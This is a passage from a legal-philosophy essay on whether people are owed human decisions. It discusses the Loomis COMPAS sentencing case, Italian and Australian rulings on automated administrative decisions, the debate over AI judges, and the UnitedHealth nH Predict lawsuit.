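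A more radical reply, from *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), is that the state should not take away basic procedural rights, especially from vulnerable people, even if people would be better off on average without them. This view explains why a claimant might be entitled to a hearing that makes the system slightly less accurate. But it doesn't help the claimant Huq is worried about, who never asks for a hearing.

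Appeals could help her more if others could bring them on her behalf. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems, which would let a tenants' association or a union challenge a factor that harms many of its members. Regulators could also require companies to look for similar cases after a successful appeal. An agency that confused one customer with someone else because it matched people by name alone could search its records for everyone it matched that way and correct their scores, whether or not they have complained.

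## A sentence in Wisconsin and teaching posts in Italy: individual judgment by the state

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin, partly because the judge had considered a score that predicted his conduct from the conduct of other people. Loomis argued that the court owed him a sentence based on his own case. An appeal can correct wrong data or add a missing fact, but neither would have resolved this complaint.

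### A risk score at a sentencing hearing

Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other charges, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them.

The judge also received a background report with scores from COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, which cover conduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still used them to argue about the sentence. The judge refused probation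 because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and gave him six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process for three reasons: he could not check its accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret, it relied on group data, and it took his sex into account. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments but restricted how judges may use such scores.

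The court answered the objection about accuracy by saying that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, such as the entry that police had arrested him 12 times. But he could not find out whether six arrests would have given him a lower score. The EU's judges later required much more disclosure than this for a phone contract.

The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The court held that including sex made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women. Loomis cited a case in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although statistics on drinking supported the difference. But that case concerned equal protection, and Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim.

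The court took the complaint about group data more seriously. It accepted that a sentence might not be individualised if the score were "the determinative factor", but thought that a score considered with other evidence gives the judge a fuller picture of the defendant. Judges may therefore use a score to help assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, as long as it does not determine the answer. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must name other factors that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together, because a judge who finds that a defendant cannot be supervised safely in the community has usually decided to imprison him.

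Every background report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
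- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings give judges reasons to doubt a score but no way to adjust it. A judge who reads about the studies of minority offenders cannot tell whether to treat a black defendant's score of eight as a seven, a five or an eight.

### What makes a score determinative

The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same one without the score. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result and added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it.

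This leaves two ways to understand "determinative". A score might be determinative only if it settles the sentence by itself, in which case it may still change the outcome of a close case. Or it might be determinative whenever the sentence would have been different without it. A judge could then use the score only when it made no difference, which would make it pointless. The first reading makes more sense of the ruling but protects defendants less. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica, in *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, that other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely.

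The trial judge's assurance is also weak evidence. He gave it after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and it is hard for anyone who has read a risk score to know how they would have seen the file without it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done, whereas in Wisconsin the defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor.

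The judge said the score reinforced what he had concluded from Loomis's record. But COMPAS bases its scores largely on criminal history, so the judge was partly counting the same arrests twice. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. She wrote that her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief, then repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

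### How American courts have treated the ruling

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and the Court invited the federal government to comment. The U.S. Solicitor General's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* recommended against hearing it. The Court declined in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. The ruling therefore remained in force in Wisconsin, but the Court's refusal did not endorse it or make it binding on other states.

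Iowa's highest court has avoided the constitutional question. In three cases in 2018, it held that defendants had not properly objected to a risk tool at sentencing and so could not raise due process on appeal (American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018)). In the leading case, *State v. Gordon*, a lower court had found that no legislation supported using the tool at sentencing, but the Iowa Supreme Court held that the lower court should not have considered the issue. In January 2024 it again refused a defendant a new sentencing hearing (Midpage's *State of Iowa v. Demetrias Alan Martin* (2024)).

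Courts often require timely objections so that the trial judge can fix a problem immediately. This rule is hard to meet when the problem is a risk score, because the defence lawyer has to know what is wrong with the tool by the day of the hearing. Wisconsin's highest court could not get clear answers about COMPAS even after months of litigation.

### Italian teachers posted by software

Italy hired many teachers under a 2015 school reform and used software to assign them to posts across the country. In April 2019 the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of upper secondary teachers who had sued the education ministry over their postings. It held that officials must explain an algorithm's technical formula as a legal rule that people can understand and courts can review.

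In a second case, the software had sent teachers to provinces far from home, although provinces they had asked for had vacancies. The ministry argued that the algorithm simply put the ministry's instructions into mathematical form. A lower court had ruled for the teachers because the ministry had left the whole procedure to an unknown algorithm, without any administrative activity by officials.

The Consiglio di Stato, in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), agreed that the teachers should win but gave a different reason. It thought that the state should generally be encouraged to automate repetitive work based on objective criteria, because software is faster and excludes careless or malicious officials. It saw no reason in principle to keep software out of discretionary decisions either. But it derived three principles from European law:

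- Knowability: people have a right to know that an automated decision concerns them and to receive meaningful, comprehensible information about its logic.
- Non-exclusivity: an algorithm may not be the only basis of a decision that significantly affects someone. A human must be able to check the result and either confirm or reject it.
- Non-discrimination: the authority must correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects, even if the algorithm is comprehensible and a human takes part.

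The ministry lost because nobody could understand how the software had assigned the posts, not because a human was missing from the process. The software's makers could not rely on confidentiality, because a company that supplies tools for exercising public power must accept the transparency that comes with it. On this point the Italian judges were much stricter than the court in Wisconsin, which let Northpointe keep its method secret and required a warning about the secrecy.

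Non-exclusivity seems to conflict with the judges' praise for software that leads directly to a final decision. Perhaps an official does not have to reconsider every teacher's posting, as long as the ministry can examine the results and correct any mistakes. If so, the principle is less demanding than California's requirement of a human check before a dismissal. The judges did not specify when the human must act or how many cases she must look at.

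### Similar rules from different law

The Italian judges cited *Loomis* as evidence that non-exclusivity matters worldwide. The two courts reached similar rules on different legal grounds. Wisconsin's rule comes from the constitutional right to due process and the state's tradition of individualised sentencing, while Italy's comes from Article 22 of the GDPR. The Italian judges stated their rule without mentioning the article's exceptions for contracts, consent and authorising laws.

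But the rules restrict different things. *Loomis* limits the weight of a score, while the Italian principle of non-exclusivity requires a human with the power to reject the result. Suppose a judge examines every file and then always follows the score because she believes it predicts better than she can. She may satisfy non-exclusivity, since she could reject the score, but she violates *Loomis*. Now suppose an authority lets three programs vote on each case with no human involved. No single score is determinative, but the authority violates non-exclusivity.

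The EU's own judges have also required the state to examine cases individually, as *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* describes. In 2006 they ruled against Spain for refusing entry to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens solely because Germany had entered alerts about them in a shared database, without giving reasons. They held that Spain should have checked whether either of them was a genuine and serious threat. In 2022 the judges considered the automated screening of airline passengers, in which about five of every six matches had proved wrong. They required a non-automated review of every match and held that the reviewer's conclusion must take precedence over the computer's.

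### A tax letter that nobody had decided to send

An Australian case shows how requiring human thought in a decision can hurt the person affected. In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed about 821,000 Australian dollars in tax and 335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, spoke to him and then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, which Celantano had not read, offered to accept 839,115.43 dollars by the end of January, a "payout figure" that included interest. A bank that had seen the letter lent Pintarich the money, and he paid on time. The tax office later refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded a further 344,604.90 dollars.

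Pintarich argued that the letter was a decision, so the tax office could not decide again. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him two to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, cleared the whole debt, but held that a decision requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. Celantano had not yet made up his mind about the interest, so there was no decision. The Tax Institute (2018) reported that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success.

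Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, writing that the expectation that human thought lies behind a decision may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions. He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would see it as a decision. If an official dictates a letter, then signs and sends it without noticing a typing error, the agency cannot say later that it made no decision.

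Kerr's test is better. The majority called the situation unusual, but agencies that send more automated letters will probably send more mistaken ones. Under the majority's test, a person refused a benefit by a program might also have no decision to challenge, unless a statute treats the program's output as a decision. The majority accepted, though, that its definition might not suit every issue. Kerr's test need not bind the state to every computer error, because an agency can sometimes set aside a legally flawed decision. The tax office had chosen not to argue this.

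If the state owes people human judgment, they should be able to complain when it is missing, and the state should not be able to use its absence to go back on a letter they relied on. In SCHUFA, the court read "decision" broadly so that people would not lose their protection, whereas the Australian majority's definition left Pintarich without it.

### The claim to judgment as an individual

Loomis's complaint about group data rests on the moral claim that the state owes each person judgment as an individual, not as a member of a statistical class.

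Individual judgment can't mean judgment without generalisations. The trial judge inferred from Loomis's past failures under supervision that he would fail again. That prediction about one man also relies on a pattern among many people, so the warning that COMPAS identifies only high-risk groups applies equally to the judge's reasoning. Human judges also generalise from fewer cases than COMPAS does, often without saying so. The Wisconsin court had cautioned in an earlier case against conclusions about human nature that merely seem right at the moment.

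The claim is more convincing if it concerns how the state uses generalisations. A statistic describes how often people in a class reoffend, but not which of them will. Before the state imprisons someone based on it, the decision-maker should look for facts that make it misleading in that person's case, and should be free to depart from it. This matters especially because people can change. Loomis can't reduce his 12 arrests by behaving better from now on, so a decision based mainly on such facts gives him little credit for doing so.

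The Spanish case supports this version of the claim. German officials had entered the alerts, and Spain wronged the two Algerians by adopting the result without examining it. The fault would have been the same if software had entered the alerts.

A second reason for individual judgment applies to punishment in particular. A sentence is partly a response to what the defendant did, and the later conduct of other people with similar records does not affect how much he is to blame. The Wisconsin court relied on this reasoning when it barred judges from using scores to set the length of a sentence. But the reasoning counts against lengthening punishment because of any prediction, including a human one, so it does not favour judges over software.

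The use of sex raises a separate problem. Even if Loomis offered evidence that he was unlike other men with his record, and an open-minded judge accepted it, he could still object that the state should not start by counting his sex against him. That objection is about equality, and a thorough examination of his file would not answer it.

### Two defendants with the same score

Suppose two men plead guilty to stealing cars. Each has seven earlier arrests for theft and a score of eight out of ten for risk of reoffending. Of every 100 people with that score, 60 reoffend within two years.

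The second man's medical records show that he committed all his thefts while taking a drug for restless legs that can cause compulsive behaviour. His doctor stopped the drug a year ago, and he has not stolen since. The tool has no field for this information. Its figure of 60 in 100 can be accurate for the group and still be a poor guide to him, because very few of the 100 have a similar history. Studies of the tool's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem.

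A judge who gives him probation is still generalising, since she assumes that people who steal under the influence of a drug usually stop when they come off it. She has put him in a smaller, more relevant class. It is true, then, that humans generalise too, but that does not excuse a decision-maker who ignores the better generalisation. The drug also makes him less to blame for his past thefts, which no prediction about other people could show.

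The first man may receive the same sentence that the score alone would have suggested, if the judge looks for such a fact and finds none. The judge still owed him the search, because nobody could know beforehand which of the two men it would help. However, the search depends on his lawyer, who may have had 20 minutes to read the file, and on the judge, who may find excuses more readily for people who remind her of herself. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 per cent of cases, but that figure does not show whether they disagree in the right cases.

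### An AI system that reads the whole file

COMPAS could not take the drug into account because it works from a fixed set of inputs. A language model could read the medical records, find that the thefts began and ended with the prescription, and explain why this matters. It would also be fast enough to do this for every defendant, including any whose lawyer missed the connection.

Reading the whole file would not always be enough, because police and probation officers choose much of what goes into it. If nobody requested the medical records, neither a judge nor an AI system would learn about the drug from the file. The system would have to question the defendant and ask for documents, as a good judge does at a hearing. It would also have to be free to depart from the score, because a system instructed to recommend prison for everyone above seven would cost more than COMPAS without judging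 defendants any more individually.

An authority could test whether the system responds to individuals. It could take 100 old files and add to each a fact that ought to matter, such as the drug, then take another 100 and add one that ought not to, such as an expensive school. If the system does respond to individuals, its recommendations should change often in the first group and rarely in the second. Human judges could take the same test, and some would probably do badly.

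A system that passed would meet the claim to individual judgment at least as well as a judge who skims the file. The claim therefore supports a right to a human decision against tools like COMPAS, but not against every machine. The Italian principle of non-exclusivity would still require a human who could reject the system's conclusion. The Consiglio di Stato imposed that requirement partly so that a public body legally responsible for the decision could always be identified.

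## The proposal to replace judges with AI: answerability and reciprocity

An AI system that could read a defendant's whole file and respond to whatever was unusual about him might make a human judge unnecessary. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American legal scholar Eugene Volokh proposed that courts use AI judges once the AI's opinions persuade legal experts as often as human judges' opinions do. His main critics argue that a judge must follow the law and not just produce rulings that match it, must be answerable for the ruling, or must be someone whom others could judge in the same way. These objections do not depend on AI making more mistakes.

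### A test for AI judges

Volokh proposes a contest to test whether an AI program can judge cases. The program and ten ordinary judges would write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read them without knowing which came from the program. The program would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's did. It wouldn't need to match the best judges, because most litigants don't appear before them.

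Under Volokh's proposal, courts would adopt AI judges gradually. AI would first interpret for witnesses, then write briefs for lawyers, then draft opinions for judges to check. If judges almost never had to correct the drafts, Volokh would let the AI decide cases alone, much as a law firm stops checking an associate's work once she becomes a partner. Businesses could try AI in private arbitration, where both sides agree to it, long before anyone imposed it on criminal defendants. He thinks replacing federal judges would require a constitutional amendment.

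Volokh sees a drawback in keeping a human judge to approve the drafts, because the judge may bring back human prejudices, such as friendship with one of the lawyers or a hope of promotion. An AI judge is also easier to test for prejudice. Evaluators can give it the same case twice, changing only a witness's race, and erase its memory of the first version in between.

The weak part of the proposal is that it measures success by persuasion. Volokh reasons that if an opinion persuades experts, they must think the result correct, so they can't sensibly call its author a bad judge. But a skilled advocate can often persuade people of either side of a close case. Volokh's AI judge would write the best opinion it could for each side and issue the more persuasive one, which helps only if the better legal position is usually the more persuasive.

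Evaluators could check this by having the program write opinions for both sides of 20 cases and showing each side's opinions to a different panel. If each set persuaded its panel in 15 cases, the program would have convinced experts of opposite results in at least ten. Success with a single panel would then be weak evidence that the program had found the right answer. Having one panel read both opinions in each case would be a better test.

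### AI in courts and arbitration today

Judges already use AI for parts of their work, including drafting. Althouse (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that more than 60 per cent of judges in a survey had used it, and points out that this counts only those who admitted it. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses AI to produce chronologies that would take his law clerks up to an hour. Another federal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

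Appeal courts have started to set limits on judges' use of AI. Judge Edith Jones used a senator's words to warn in an opinion that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" (quoted in Legal Tech Monitor, *In Opinion Footnote, 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judge's AI Use*, 2026). She added that the public must not come to believe that judges outsource their judgment to AI.

Private arbitration has gone a little further, as Volokh expected. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* describes how Bridget McCormack, as Michigan's chief justice, reviewed complaints that lower judges had failed to consider key evidence or rule on parts of a case. McCormack now runs the American Arbitration Association, which introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. A human arbitrator still reviews the draft award before issuing it, so the system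 is closer to Nevada's unemployment appeals than to a court without judges.

Supporters hope AI will help people who cannot afford a lawyer. Stephanos Bibas, a federal appeals judge, has said it could drive the cost of legal help "way down". The Nation (2026) quotes him and objects that private companies build these tools for profit and keep their workings secret, so losing parties cannot examine or challenge them on appeal. This objection concerns who owns the tools, and a state could meet it by building its own or refusing to buy secret ones.

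### How models have decided test cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in an international war crimes case, varying how sympathetically the papers portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but, unlike the human judges, did not respond to the sympathetic portrayal.

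Law students had also taken part in the original experiment, and GPT-4o decided much as they had. Posner and Saran ranked the model below the professional judges because ranking it above them would have implied that students judge better than professionals. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes their view that human judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because judges can depart from rules that would lead to bad outcomes.

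That conclusion is open to doubt. A judge who responds to how likeable a defendant sounds might be showing good sense or bias, and the experiment doesn't show which. The results for human judges are also rough, because the 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, with about eight for each.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), the same two researchers tested a later model, GPT-5, on a dispute about which state's law governed a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, whereas federal judges did so 52 per cent of the time. Some of the judges may have departed from the law because they thought it unfair in this case. Even so, the model's performance was what Volokh had hoped for on a question with a correct legal answer.

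### Matching the law and following it

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas replies to Volokh by considering only a narrow idea of the rule of law, which requires general, public, clear and stable rules and officials who decide as those rules require. He leaves out democracy, fairness in exceptional cases and mercy. This approach favours AI, because following rules seems to be what a consistent machine would do best.

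He begins by distinguishing conformity with a rule from compliance with it. A decision conforms to a rule if it is the decision the rule calls for. A judge complies with the rule only if she takes it into account and it guides her decision. Volokh asks only for conformity.

An eviction case shows the difference. A landlord wants to evict a tenant who paid her rent late, and the law allows this unless he has accepted late payments in the past without objecting. He accepted three but objected by letter each time, so the tenant should lose. An AI judge rules against her because, in the cases it learned from, landlords represented by his law firm nearly always won. It then writes an opinion that cites the three letters. The ruling conforms to the law, and the opinion may be excellent, but the letters did not affect the result, because the tenant would have lost even if the landlord had never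 objected.

Tasioulas thinks compliance matters because the rule of law exists to respect people's rational autonomy, their capacity to weigh reasons and act on their own judgment. The tenant could work out in advance that the landlord's letters put her home at risk. The court fully respects that capacity only if it also decides her case on the basis of those letters.

He raises four questions about whether an AI judge could explain itself in the way this requires:

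- Does an explanation exist? Sometimes even the developers cannot say why a system reached a result, or a company knows but keeps it secret.
- Can an ordinary person understand it?
- Does it justify the decision? A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies did so by looking for snow in the picture. This explains its answers but gives no good reason for them.
- Did the justification help to produce the decision? Volokh accepts that an AI judge's stated reasons might only support the result and not be why it reached it. Tasioulas calls such reasons a "fool's gold version" of the real thing.

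Volokh replies that human judges also find it hard to know why they believed a witness, and that they often write opinions to justify a reaction they have already had. This is fair, but it does not help the tenant if the law firm's name decided her case. A better reply is that a court can test for the problem, much as it could test whether a system responds to individuals. If removing the three letters reliably changed the ruling and changing the law firm's name did not, the court could reasonably conclude that the system was relying on the letters.

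Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), thinks that no such test could justify using AI judges. He imagines a world where the patterns in existing texts fully determine future texts, and a monster that knows all of these patterns. The monster can predict, word for word, a human judge's ruling that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why he should pay, the monster can only cite how often certain characters appear together. That explains why the ruling contains those words, but it doesn't give Tom a reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that real AI judges would have the same defect, because they also work by correlation.

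The argument succeeds against the monster, which by definition can only predict text. It is less convincing against a system that tells Tom he owes the money for a coat, considers his claim that he has already paid, and reverses its ruling when he produces the receipt. Correlations may underlie all of this, but brain cells underlie a human judge's reasoning, and we don't usually conclude from this that she has no reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that a human ruling can have a causal explanation too, such as a missed lunch, as long as the judge can also justify it. Whether an AI system can justify its rulings seems to depend on how the particular system behaves, but he tries to settle the question for all of them.

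### Who stands behind the ruling

AI systems' explanations might improve, so Tasioulas also appeals to answerability, which he thinks better explanations could not supply. A human judge commits herself to the law, to deciding as it requires, and to her ruling as what it requires in this case. Because she makes these commitments herself, she can take responsibility for the ruling, and the tenant can hold her answerable for it. No kind of AI system now in prospect can step back and consider whether to commit itself to the law, so in his view none can be answerable.

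He believes an answerable judge is worth having even for people who lose their cases. The tenant may think the ruling is badly wrong and still value that someone considered her argument and took responsibility for rejecting it.

The people who choose, design and install an AI judge are answerable for the system as a whole, to everyone it affects. The official who bought it can explain to the tenant why the court wanted it, but he never heard her argument about the three payments, so he cannot tell her why it failed.

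Human judges often provide less answerability than this account suggests. Volokh notes that many of their rulings are a single line with no reasons, and that most judges refuse to discuss past cases. Tasioulas answers that human judging at least allows for real answerability, and so gives people something to hope for. That is a good reason to demand fuller rulings from human judges, but not to prefer a person's unexplained ruling to a machine's full explanation.

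A court could also have an official adopt each AI ruling as her own. She would be answerable in Tasioulas's sense only if she had considered the case and was ready to defend the result. At 60 rulings an hour, she would be no more answerable than the hurried reviewer of Uber's fraud flags. Considering each case takes time, so a court that wants more answerability can save less by using AI.

Tasioulas's third value is reciprocity. The tenant plans her life by rules she can understand, and the judge decides by the same rules because he has accepted them too. At a hearing they reason with each other about what the rules require. Tasioulas compares this with two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes something and hurries off. The doctor who treats free citizens might prescribe the same medicine, but he explains the illness and persuades the patient to accept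 the treatment, so the patient takes part in the cure.

He does not call for a general ban on AI judges, but wants courts to weigh these values against speed, cost and consistency in each area of law. By one estimate he cites, only 46 per cent of the world's population lives under the protection of the law, and courts have backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A tenant who would otherwise wait four years for the return of her deposit might reasonably prefer an AI ruling this month, even though nobody would answer for it. Someone facing life in prison has much stronger grounds to insist on a human judge. The argument therefore supports a right that can be outweighed, more easily in small disputes than in grave ones.

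### Judges who could be defendants

Another argument concerns the judge's position in society rather than her reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend role-reversibility, the condition that anyone who judges could also be judged in the same way. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that she could one day be convicted under the same law. They argue that this makes a democracy's judgments a form of self-rule. An AI judge could not be tried under the law it applies, so in their view the legal system will not be ready for AI judges until AI systems can also be defendants. The argument is meant to hold even if machines come to judge better than people in every measurable respect.

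A review in Jotwell supports them and observes that authoritarian states are among the most eager to automate judgments of guilt. That association is weak evidence, because a democracy could also vote to adopt AI judges and later reverse that vote.

It is hard to say how real the vulnerability has to be. A judge with a secure salary and a paid-off house will almost certainly never face eviction, and an asylum judge who is a citizen cannot apply to her own country for asylum. If judges must really be exposed to the kind of decision they make, many human judges fail the condition. If they only need to live under the same legal system, the condition is easy for humans to meet but seems less important.

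Role-reversibility might also apply to the people who choose the judge. Voters and legislators who introduce an AI judge for theft could all be tried by it. They would be ruling themselves through the machine much as they do through a statute, which cannot be tried or punished either. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that someone still has to apply a statute, and that it matters then that the person deciding could also be put on trial.

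In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects that role-reversibility is valuable because of the ends it serves. Human judges may need it to achieve those ends, but AI judges might achieve them in another way. For example, a human judge who stood above the law might become careless or cruel, and knowing that she could be a defendant restrains her. A machine with no comfort or status to protect may not need that restraint.

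### Whether a machine can show mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) replied in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that at least one of these ends, mercy, is impossible to automate "even in principle". They argue that mercy is central to a humane legal system and that role-reversibility makes it easier.

Mercy here means leniency that the offender does not deserve. Suppose a program lowers the sentence of every thief who is the sole carer for a child. The rules entitle a thief who meets this condition to the lower sentence. On this view, a program that decides by fixed criteria can apply more generous rules but cannot show mercy, because mercy goes beyond what the rules require.

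The view seems to define mercy too narrowly. Tasioulas points out that legal rules can express mercy, as when sentencing guidelines treat an offender's repentance as a reason for leniency. And because a language model does not need a fixed list of criteria, it could read a letter from the thief's daughter and recommend a lighter sentence for reasons that no guideline mentions.

Volokh would test for compassion by having the panel judge which opinions are the most compassionate as well as the most legally sound. If the AI won, its rulings would be compassionate whether or not the AI was. This test works for anyone who cares only about the sentence imposed. But a friend who forgives a debt does more than a computer error that deletes it, even though the borrower owes nothing in either case, because the friend had a claim and chose to give it up. When a judge acting for the community shows mercy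 to a thief who wronged it, the thief may likewise receive something more than a shorter sentence. A legislature that installed a lenient program could also claim to have shown him mercy, but only as one of thousands of people it had never heard of.

Brennan-Marquez may have softened his position. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave in February, describes mercy as "far harder to automate" than justice, which leaves open the possibility that mercy could be automated.

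It is also unclear how mercy could support a right to a human judge. Tasioulas (2025), in *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, lists mercy among the values that matter even though we do not think we have a right to them. If nobody has a right to mercy, an AI judge does not violate a right simply by withholding it. But a defendant might still have a right to a judge who is capable of mercy, just as a prisoner with no right to parole may have a right to a hearing before a board that could grant it.

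### If AI judges were more consistent and more lenient

American asylum decisions are a hard case for defenders of human judges. In a study that Tasioulas takes from the book *Noise*, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent, although officials had assigned the cases at random. Suppose that human judges admit 450 of every 1,000 applicants. Suppose also that an AI judge would treat similar applicants alike and admit 600, all of whom qualify under the law.

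It would then no longer be true that people decide more fairly, that only someone who could suffer a judgment will show restraint in making it, or that machines are bound to be harsh. Three other premises of the case for human judges would still hold: nobody would be answerable for having made the particular decision, the applicant and the judge would not be reasoning together under a law that binds them both, and no person would have chosen to be merciful.

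The surviving premises describe real losses, but few applicants would give up a 15-point better chance of safety to avoid them. If the right to a human decision belongs to the affected person, this suggests she should be able to waive it. She could then choose the AI judge, or refuse it if she cared more about facing a person.

Letting people waive a human decision is less suitable for criminal sentences. A court punishes in the name of the whole community, which has its own interest in someone taking responsibility for locking a person up. Victims may have that interest too, particularly if the machine is lenient. A defendant's preference for an AI judge might therefore be a reason to allow one, but not a decisive reason. This makes answerability a stronger ground for keeping human judges in criminal courts than in most others, though it makes the requirement a public safeguard as well as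 a right of the defendant.

### The dignity of the judge's office

Some people fear that AI will damage the dignity of the courts. Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (2026), distinguish two kinds of dignity that people with this fear can confuse. Every human being has intrinsic dignity, which others can disrespect but no technology can reduce. Judges also have the dignity of their office, which depends on public trust, ritual and how well they do the job. A corrupt or incompetent judge can damage the dignity of the office, and AI could weaken it too.

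The office of judge earns respect largely because judges interpret the law and give reasons for their decisions. Tamez and Symons warn that if AI supplies the interpretation and the reasons, judges become overseers of a machine's output. They may also lose the skill to oversee it well. US federal judges still rely heavily on sentencing guidelines even though the Supreme Court made them advisory, and an AI draft could anchor judges in a similar way. Tamez and Symons would still allow AI in courts, but they recommend transparent systems, training for judges, and having AI assist while the judge still provides the justification.

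This dignity belongs to the judge, so losing it does not directly wrong the tenant or the asylum seeker. Tamez and Symons allow that it might be good for some social roles to lose dignity, and a court where one judge admits 5 per cent of applicants and another admits 88 per cent may deserve less respect than it gets. Litigants have an indirect interest in the judge's dignity, because people accept unwelcome rulings more readily from a court they respect, and judges who still practise legal reasoning are better able to notice when an AI system gets the law wrong.

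### Whether people find AI hearings fair

Volokh concedes that if the public will not accept AI judges, that may be reason enough not to use them, even if its refusal is irrational. He expects attitudes to change with experience. In a 1969 poll, 26 per cent of Americans approved of in vitro fertilisation and 62 per cent disapproved. By 1978, the year of the first birth by this method, 60 per cent approved and 28 per cent disapproved.

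Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) reports two experiments on attitudes to AI judges. Participants read about legal proceedings and rated those before a human judge as fairer than similar ones before an AI. The gap shrank, and in some comparisons disappeared, when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could understand.

A court could adopt these improvements cheaply, since an AI system can hear everyone and explain every ruling. But a human judge can also hold a hearing and explain her ruling. To conclude that people are indifferent between AI and human judges, researchers need to compare them when both hold hearings and explain their rulings. If people rate an AI decision made after a hearing the same as a human decision made without one, that shows only that they value being heard, perhaps as much as they value having a human judge.

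Surprisingly, the participants preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to reach more accurate results and consider the case more thoroughly. Doubts about whether an AI judge would let the parties speak, or understand their point of view, mattered less. If this is right, much of the gap might close as people learn how accurate AI judges are. That would not weaken Tasioulas's claim that answerability is valuable, which doesn't depend on most people noticing when it is missing.

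People with more at stake may have different preferences from those who read about an imaginary case. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, would prefer an algorithm to a human judge, but she reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer the human, even when they know that the human might make more errors.

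## Care refused by an insurer's algorithm: dignity and recognition

In the autumn of 2023 the American insurer UnitedHealth told Glennette Kell several times that it would stop paying for her nursing care. She says she asked each time which doctor had decided this, and that the company refused to tell her. A name might have helped her appeal, but a patient may also want to know that somebody thought about her before sending her home, even if the decision was correct. Some philosophers think human dignity requires an insurer to have a person consider her case, however accurate its software is.

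### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Kell is suing UnitedHealth in Minnesota, together with other patients and the families of patients who have died. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private company provides the public health insurance available to Americans from age 65. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of letting software called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for care after a hospital stay. The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients and predicts how long she will need care.

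Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He spent about a month in a nursing home without exercise before he could begin physical therapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 to 20 July, then wrote, "More inpatient days at the skilled nursing facility are not medically necessary." His therapist was still recording weakness and paralysis. His family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later.

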